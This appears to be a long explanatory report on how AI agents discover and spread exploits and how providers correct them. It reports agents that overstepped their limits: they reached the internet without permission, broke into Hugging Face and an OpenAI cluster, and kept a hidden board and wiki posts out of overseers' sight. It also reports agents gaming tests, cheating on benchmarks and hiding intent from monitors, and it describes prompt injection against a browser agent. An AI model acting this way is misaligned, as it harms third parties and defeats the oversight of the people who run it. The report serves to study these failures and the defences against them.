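*Legal Zero-Days* also introduced legal puzzles to test whether AI could find flaws of this kind. The models available in 2025 could not find them reliably.

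### Searching a bill before it becomes law

The same searches could help legislators, as Schneier has suggested. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that its model recovered more than half of the historical amendments, many of which lawmakers had adopted only after people exploited the gaps. It also offers a checklist of recurring weaknesses: fragile thresholds, exploitable definitions, limits that apply per person or company, procedural delays and contradictory clauses.

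Suppose a bill offers a grant of up to $50,000 per company. A model might find that one owner could register ten companies and collect $500,000. The drafters could then count all companies with the same owner as one. A second search might find that the owner could register the companies in relatives' names, and the drafters could extend the rule to companies under the same control. The rubric experiment suggests that this second search is worth the effort, because the first repair often leaves an exploit open.

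Somebody would still have to build a simulation for a new bill, without the record of actual abuse that helped the researchers decide which actions to include in SocioHack's historical settings. Drafters could instead ask a model for schemes without simulating them, but then they would depend on its legal judgment, which was the weak point in the tax tests.

An audit that finds 61% of the loopholes misses the other 39%, and a stronger model might later find many of those. A fairer test than SocioHack would give a model laws passed after its training data ended, record the loopholes it found, and compare them with those people later used. The model could not have memorized the answers, but the test could take years to produce a result.

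Human experts would need to review the suggestions in any case. The SocioHack paper describes its model's output as hypotheses, not legal advice, and says that a specialist must verify each loophole before anyone acts on it. A finance ministry that received 340 suggested schemes for every 10 that worked would need many hours of expert time before each budget and would have to compete for those experts with the companies that want to use the schemes.

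## How one agent's discovery reached others

The experiments with SocioHack and tax law measured how well models find loopholes, but not how a discovery spreads from one running agent to another. It can spread in four ways. Copies of one model may each find the same exploit because they search in similar ways. An agent may leave notes or messages that others read. Training may reward an exploit and build it into the next version of the model. And an agent may post the exploit on a public website, where any system with web access can read it.

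The right repair depends on how the discovery spread, because deleting a message doesn't undo what training has already changed in a model, and retraining the model doesn't remove a page from the web. Agents run by OpenAI provided some evidence of all four routes between May and July 2026.

### A message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI was training and testing several new models that summer. It intended most of their agents to work separately, but they shared one internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in this service on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and write their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

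In July, agents used a later version of the board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table compares what the agents did with how people responded.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves the first message | |
| About 26 May | Some reach the internet without permission, partly with information from the board | An internal team sees an agent using the board |
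| 26–27 June | Some gain administrator access to the package service | An alert leads on-call staff to the board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use causes an outage | Staff take the service offline, fix it and rebuild it, which wipes the board. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | They start a new board by a different route | |
| 10–13 July | They find exposed Hugging Face passwords and break into the company's systems | Hugging Face locks them out |
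| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces the attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | Some gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation, which finds the link to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI discloses it on 21 July |

The first clean-up began 54 days after the first message. OpenAI's staff then needed only about a day to block the flaw they had found and report it to the software's vendor. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, in noticing the activity and agreeing that it was serious.

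Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed work believing it had solved the problem, but some agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours.

### How fast the board grew

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt reconstructed what happened next from the messages and the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

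The main board began late on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an apparently impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

This is much slower than the instant sharing assumed in the earlier calculation, because each agent had to find the board itself. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used it. The number using it rose again on 10 and 11 July, when the company started more agents.

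An exploit spread within hours among agents already on the board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server release data it should have kept private. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and by the afternoon hundreds had dropped other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period took part. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the escalation to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters took under 13 hours.

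The board also let agents build on work they could not have done alone. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget and went on to assign work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received a task that traced back to this second agent. Agents close to the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would inform the rest. After one such agent did not come back, others posted warnings about the test, a danger that an isolated copy could have discovered only by failing in the same way.

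### Why the first sighting led nowhere

Some OpenAI staff knew of the board more than five weeks before the outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

The staff on call on 27 June had also come across the board. They traced an alert about unusual network activity to a cybersecurity test and had to decide whether to stop the test. Such tests require hacking, which may have made the activity look less alarming, although OpenAI does not give this as the reason. In July the responders treated the outage as a software break-in. They revoked passwords and blocked the flaw, and the board disappeared only as a side effect of the rebuilding.

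OpenAI is still reviewing how this happened, but its remedies suggest what was missing. It is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert would have helped in July, but it would have made less difference in May and June, when people had already seen the board and either did not tell the right colleagues or did not think it serious enough to stop the work.

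### Invented twice or copied

When two agents use the same trick, an outsider usually can't tell whether one copied the other, but the transcripts from OpenAI sometimes show which it was. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up its own mailbox in response to the clutter. Wijk and colleagues believe it had not seen the first. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt "this new convention". If so, agents had the idea independently at least twice before there is clear evidence of copying.

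More than one agent came up with the message board independently. Agents had begun exchanging messages in another part of the package service several hours before the main board started, and the agent that founded the main board did not know about these exchanges. Dozens of agents then answered the founder's message. Most of them had replied after finding what it had written, but the founder concluded that they had all discovered messaging simultaneously.

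*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a more controlled test of how alike copies are. Each group of nine copies could complete up to eight jobs if the copies spread their requests well. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each copy had a different number in its prompt, and fell to 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Overall, the copies chose the most popular option about 74% of the time in both cases, but copies in the same group were more likely to choose it together when they had the same number.

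Copies with the same instructions tend to make the same choices, so blocking communication between them won't stop several from finding the same exploit. Small differences in their inputs may be enough to make some models' choices vary, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever number it was given.

### What training kept

Wiping the board in July removed the messages, but the agents that built the new board had been in training while the old one existed, and OpenAI thinks this mattered. It reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed systems outside the task more often.

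The discovery spread through ordinary reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Every later instance of the model starts with the changed tendencies, even if it never reads a message from another agent. SocioHack found that loophole skills carried over from one subject to another, which suggests that such tendencies can extend beyond the task that produced them.

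OpenAI believes the communication grew out of a behavior it had taught deliberately. It trains some agents to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and agents without the tool sometimes looked for a substitute.

All of this is weaker evidence than the messages. OpenAI used monitors it had improved for the purpose to look back at trends in a training run. It did not compare the model with one trained the same way but without access to a board, so nobody knows how much sooner training made the July board appear. Agents might have rebuilt it anyway, since the tests gave them similar tasks and a similar service.

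### The German wiki

Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents were posting publicly on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months.

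According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents seem to have been working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left one another answers to save time. Some posts also discussed how to get around restrictions. The agents began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the pages, but two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that pages were disappearing, made backup copies and told other agents where to look.

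A moderator removing pages by hand had little chance against so many agents. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, which only the company running them could do. One more burst followed at the start of July.

The public learned of this much later. Reuters reported on 4 September that independent researchers had discovered the posts in late August while searching the web for traces of AI agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The company also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It reported the episode to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days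 to report a serious incident, and less time for the most serious ones.

How so many agents settled on one obscure wiki is still unclear. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site during training, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Some agents may also have arrived at the wiki independently because they reason in similar ways. The researchers found the wiki after asking Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and Kimi put the wiki's software near the top of one of its lists. If an unrelated model comes up with the same idea, copies of a single model probably would too.

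The researchers also found agent activity on sites other than DseWiki, as Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the activity has not been independently confirmed, and that volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. DseWiki is good evidence that agents from one company read one another's public posts. The known cases don't yet show whether an exploit has passed to another company's models in this way.

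### Unusual conditions

OpenAI had turned off many safeguards in the Hugging Face tests to measure the models' full ability to hack. When it later repeated that kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Agents with ordinary safeguards would probably have spread far fewer exploits, although even a 100-fold reduction could leave many when a company runs millions of copies.

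The tasks pushed agents towards cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents also had much more computing time than OpenAI's customers can use, and those that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board.

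None of this improved their scores. Within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the public paper describing the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. The agents spread their false belief about the grader through the board as efficiently as they spread exploits, and hundreds of them spent days acting on it.

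The agents also quarrelled. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work. One announced a high-stakes step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, which had consequences nobody wanted. A few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The group still broke into a real company, so such an attack evidently doesn't require good coordination.

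The independent evidence also has gaps. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster, for which the company's account is the main source. The three investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. The basic counts still seem fairly secure because they come from stored messages that the investigators could trace to particular agents, but the investigators' account of why the agents acted is less certain.

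### Groups that know and don't act

Two studies from late 2026 found that groups of agents often failed to act on problems that a single agent would have dealt with. Defenders therefore may not be able to rely on many copies to share a warning, even if those copies can share an exploit.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which either one agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one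 point. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at three points.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team looked after its own part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they had found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for news articles. Letting agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and to give every agent a written safety specification. The study tested only Claude models, but the pattern resembles that among OpenAI's human staff, who saw the board several times while working on other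 problems.

Agents that serve different people have further difficulties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Agents in larger teams also left more to others. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

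Teams of agents often failed even when one agent had all the relevant facts. In a simulated clinic, urgent patients needed appointments in a full calendar, and the facts about some patients arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. Clearer instructions about whom to book and when raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

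These results don't imply that exploits will also spread poorly. The agents in the clinic and computing scenarios had to make concessions to one another, while those on OpenAI's board mostly had the same goal. An agent that reads about a working exploit can use it immediately without anyone's agreement, but a warning helps only if some agent or person is responsible for acting on it.

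## Updating every copy at once: the provider's advantage and its limits

Every copy of a model that a provider serves runs on the same *weights*, the numbers the model learns in training, and on computers that the provider controls or rents. Shared weights help an exploit spread, but they also let the provider make one change that stops all those copies from using it, rather than relying on each copy to act on a warning. If a model found a tax loophole on Monday, its provider could in principle take less than a week to stop every copy it serves from recommending it, even if the legislature needed two years to amend the law.

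### Changing the model or closing the gap

After such an update, the law would still permit the scheme, so human advisers could go on selling it and other companies' models could go on suggesting it. The update would only reduce the number of people using the scheme, and the exposure window would stay open until lawmakers acted.

In some cases, though, the gap is in the provider's own product. This is true of the best-documented central updates, OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT and to its Atlas browser. OpenAI could decide by itself that the behaviour was a fault and what to do about it. These cases are good evidence of how fast a provider can change a model, but we can learn little from them about whether it would act on a gap in somebody else's rules.

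A rule-setter that blocks one exploit may soon face the same agents trying another, unless the provider also changes the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see their teammates' attempts at a task. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents then moved to a new problem where they could see no earlier attempts. There, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

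### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In a central update, somebody reports the behaviour, the provider reproduces it, and engineers retrain or restrict the model, test the result and roll it out. OpenAI went through a short version of this process in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more flattering. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that are correct, helpful, safe and so on. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery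 in check. The ratings were a proxy for good answers, and the model had learned to score well on them.

The update did well on standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery at this stage and decided to launch the update based on the good test results and user feedback.

The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the fault clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI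 recognised the fault.

A rollback is probably the easiest kind of central update, because the replacement already exists and millions of people have used it. But it also removes whatever the update improved, and it only works if the fault arrived with a recent change. If every earlier version could also find the loophole, engineers have to train a new one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or roughly one every ten weeks, which gives some idea of the ordinary pace.

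### Searching for attacks on a browser

Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send messages for its user. Its main security problem is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or email to make the agent obey the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes what the company calls a rapid response loop.

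OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent in a simulator. The attacking model uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise its attack and try again. When it finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it, and may also adjust the agent's monitoring, standing instructions or other safeguards. In December 2025, this process produced a retrained agent that OpenAI rolled out to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also add methods it sees real attackers use to this process.

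OpenAI has two advantages over outsiders in this search. It can read the agent's full reasoning, which it hides from users, and it can use a lot of computing power. The attacking model found strategies that appeared in neither the company's tests with human attackers nor outside reports. So the defender can sometimes find and patch a gap before anyone abuses it.

OpenAI did not report how long any step of the loop took, or how often attacks succeeded before and after the update. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. Brave, a rival browser maker, warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025). The retrained agent protected only Atlas users, so users of other browsers had to wait for their own suppliers.

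### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI worked on ways to stop its models quickly. It described the results that November in *Managing frontier AI risk* and *Control Room*. *Control Room* is named after a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails or somebody tampers with it, the jobs under its control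 get no output until it recovers.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a timeline of a 20 September incident in which an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. Control Room can speed up the shutdown, but most of the time in September went to judging the alert and then to the repair.

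Noticing problems sooner costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research but not its public services, which the company says run on a more centralised system and can be taken offline in other ways. But shutting down a public model is a harder decision than halting an experiment, because hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model.

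### How well quick fixes hold

The fastest fix, short of switching the model off, is to give every copy a new instruction. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Auditors then examined all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts when they were given no warning. The rate dropped to 8.5% when the instructions included a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cutting cheating by about three-quarters overnight is valuable, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The kind of cheating also changed. The models searched for answers online less and probed the systems that ran the test more, which is worse behavior in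 an agent with access to real computers.

Retraining can fail in a less visible way when developers respond to misconduct in a model's written reasoning by training it not to have such thoughts. In research quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI found that this "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent", so an engineer who watched only the alerts would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked.

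### Copies outside the provider's reach

If 10 million running instances can use an exploit, and a provider that wants to stop it can't update 30% of them, 3 million will still be able to use it, however good the update is.

If lawmakers need 90 days to close the loophole, the 10 million instances could use it for a total of 900 million copy-days. An update after five days, about as long as the GPT-4o episode took, would cut this to 305 million: 35 million from the 7 million instances it reaches and 270 million from the 3 million it doesn't. An instant update would still leave 270 million. If only 10% of instances were out of reach, the five-day update would leave 135 million. Once a provider can act within days, reaching more instances therefore helps more than acting even faster.

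The example is pessimistic because it assumes that all 3 million copies know the exploit, and copies that had to find it themselves would use it much less. It is optimistic in another way, because the update hardly delays the next discovery. At the correlation of 0.001 used earlier, 3 million similar copies search about as well as 10 million, since both are equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent searchers.

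Copies of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to correct. A company that hosts such a model for others can filter or replace it, but a person who runs it on their own computer can ignore every later correction. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer, founder of Marketing AI Institute, said of open models that "you can't roll these things back." The main SocioHack experiments used an open-weight model, and an attack on the print-management software PaperCut also involved one.

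Customers who stay on an old version are a milder problem. Companies often build software around one specific version of a model, because a change in its behaviour could break their product. The provider still runs that version and can filter its answers or switch it off, but it normally gives notice before a shutdown. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave developers three months to move away from its GPT-4.5 Preview model. That was a routine retirement, and a provider would presumably act faster if a model had a dangerous fault.

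### Rivals and users

A provider has no control over other companies' models, and many of them have similar faults. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Customers could not have avoided the problem by switching from one of those providers to another.

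Competition can also weaken a provider's resolve. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to say so publicly.

Some users also want the exploit. The people who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its launch preferred it, even though OpenAI later judged it harmful. With a tax loophole, the preference would be stronger and easier to defend. A user who could save $10,000 through a lawful scheme has a good reason to switch to a model that still suggests it, and could fairly question an AI company's right to withhold lawful advice. A provider that blocks the scheme loses the customer, and the tax authority may lose the revenue anyway.

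A government could reduce this difficulty by asking all major providers to block a scheme on the same day, while the legislature prepares an amendment. Providers would then lose fewer customers to one another. But the government would be restricting conduct that was still legal, and the providers' agreement would not bind anyone running an open-weight model at home.

### How much the choice of model matters

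In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures that allow a comparison between providers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 20 models on 25 scenarios, which measures how often an agent cheats while doing an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

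| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Over a million similar tasks, these rates would mean about 8,000 cases of cheating with the best model and 628,000 with the worst. Few updates could reduce cheating as much as switching from the worst model to the best.

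The open-weight models cheated more often than the best closed models, so the copies that are hardest to correct may also need correction most. If 7 million of the instances in the earlier example cheated at the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra and the other 3 million at the lowest open-weight rate, the 3 million would account for about 90% of all cheating. But the two worst results came from closed Grok and Gemini models. Providers can correct the models they control, but some have evidently done so more than others, at least for this kind of fault.

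The table also suggests that customers who stay on an old version are using a model that cheats more. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones. The British and Kouremetis tests used cybersecurity tasks and mostly found more cheating, though with earlier models.

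### One model, one failure

A sensible buyer would choose a model near the top of the table. If every buyer chooses the same one, they will all share its remaining faults. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farmers who all plant one variety of a crop and can all lose their harvest to one disease.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their staff. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on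 the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own staff would have assessed the applicants independently.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systems built from shared data or models fail the same people. They compared how often every system fails a person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. Two systems that each wrongly reject 10% of applicants would both reject the same applicant 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time, or ten times as often, if they always made the same mistakes. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

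Whether sharing one model makes exploits more damaging depends on whether anyone is searching for them. Suppose ten banks check documents either with one shared model that misses 1% of forgeries or with ten independent models that each miss 5%. A random forgery fools an average of 0.1 banks in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the shared model is better. But if a criminal can keep testing forgeries until one gets past the shared model, that forgery will work at all ten banks. With independent models, the criminal would have to start again at nearly every bank.

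Once somebody notices the flaw, the shared model has the advantage again, because one update protects all ten banks, while ten separate suppliers would each have to make their own repair. A bank could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by using the shared model for most checks and a different company's model to recheck large payments.

Mistakes in an update spread just as quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT‑4o, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the roll-out took two days. A slower release would have exposed fewer people before the fault became clear. But releasing an urgent security fix slowly would leave most users unprotected for longer.

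## Software flaws: measured times to attack and to repair

OpenAI could restore an older ChatGPT for everyone in about a day because the model runs on computers the company controls. Most software runs on its users' machines, and a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it there. Attackers can strike before the vendor writes a fix or before users install it, and security companies have measured both delays for years.

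### From report to installed patch

The free program curl, which other software uses to transfer data over networks, handles flaws in a fairly typical way. In *The pressure*, its founder Daniel Stenberg (2026) says there are perhaps 30 billion copies in the world, in devices from phones to kitchen equipment.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handles a reported security flaw. Somebody reports a suspected flaw privately, and one of the seven members of the security team usually replies within an hour. The team then checks the claim, which takes from hours to several days. Most reports do not describe a security problem. When one does, the team and the reporter agree on its severity, from low to critical, and write a first patch. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known flaws. Unless the flaw is serious,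 the team usually publishes it with the next regular release. Every company that builds curl into a product then has to pass on the new version, and its customers have to install it.

Each interval comes from a different record. A project's log gives the time from report to patch. *Time to exploit* is the number of days from the release of a patch, or in some sources from the publication of the flaw, to the first attack investigators find. It is negative for a zero-day, which attackers use before a patch exists. Companies such as Qualys measure installation by scanning their customers' machines and noting when a flaw disappears. Nobody records the time between an attacker's discovery and the first attack, so measured exposure windows are too short wherever an attacker found the flaw first.

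Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, researchers keep a new flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. This gives users time to update. But the patch itself is a clue to the flaw, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one.

### Faster attacks and slower repairs

The best-known figures on attacks come from Google's security company Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean time to exploit of −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2018 and 2024, and Security Buzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* gives the 2023 figure. For repairs, Verizon's yearly report on data breaches tracks flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already used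 by attackers. Security Point Break (2026) reports the median time organisations took to fix a listed flaw completely.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit | 63 days | 5 days | −1 day | −7 days |
| Median time to patch | | | 32 days | 43 days |

The mean covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and attackers leave most flaws alone. It also depends heavily on zero-days, which are flaws attacked before a patch exists. Mandiant analysed 138 exploited flaws from 2023, and 97 of them were zero-days, according to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum. The mean therefore doesn't show that attackers reach a typical flaw seven weeks before its users repair it.

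A single zero-day that stays hidden for months can pull the mean time from patch to first attack below zero. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws ten days after their patches come out, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, yet a customer who always updated within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten.

The 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first used after a patch was available give a better idea of how long customers have to install one. CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A customer who took 43 days to install each update would have patched more than half of the flaws after attacks had begun.

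AI can't explain most of the decline. The mean had dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI agents could carry out attacks by themselves, so attacks were already outpacing repairs. Kutscher writes that even 2025 was not a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Verizon blames AI more. Its announcement, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, describes attackers using AI to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours", but by Mandiant's measure that time had already shrunk from months to days by 2023.

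Repairs became slower even though defenders did more of them. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If each flaw on each machine counts as one case, organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before an emergency forced them to, about 30% more than in 2024. But the total rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed in this way fell from about a sixth to an eighth. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) notes that Verizon compares this to a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records for the analysis.

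The 43-day median may understate how long repairs take. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, according to Information Security Buzz. With so few fixed, the median for all the flaws could not be 43 days, so the figure presumably covers only completed repairs.

### Twice as many flaws, but not twice as many attacks

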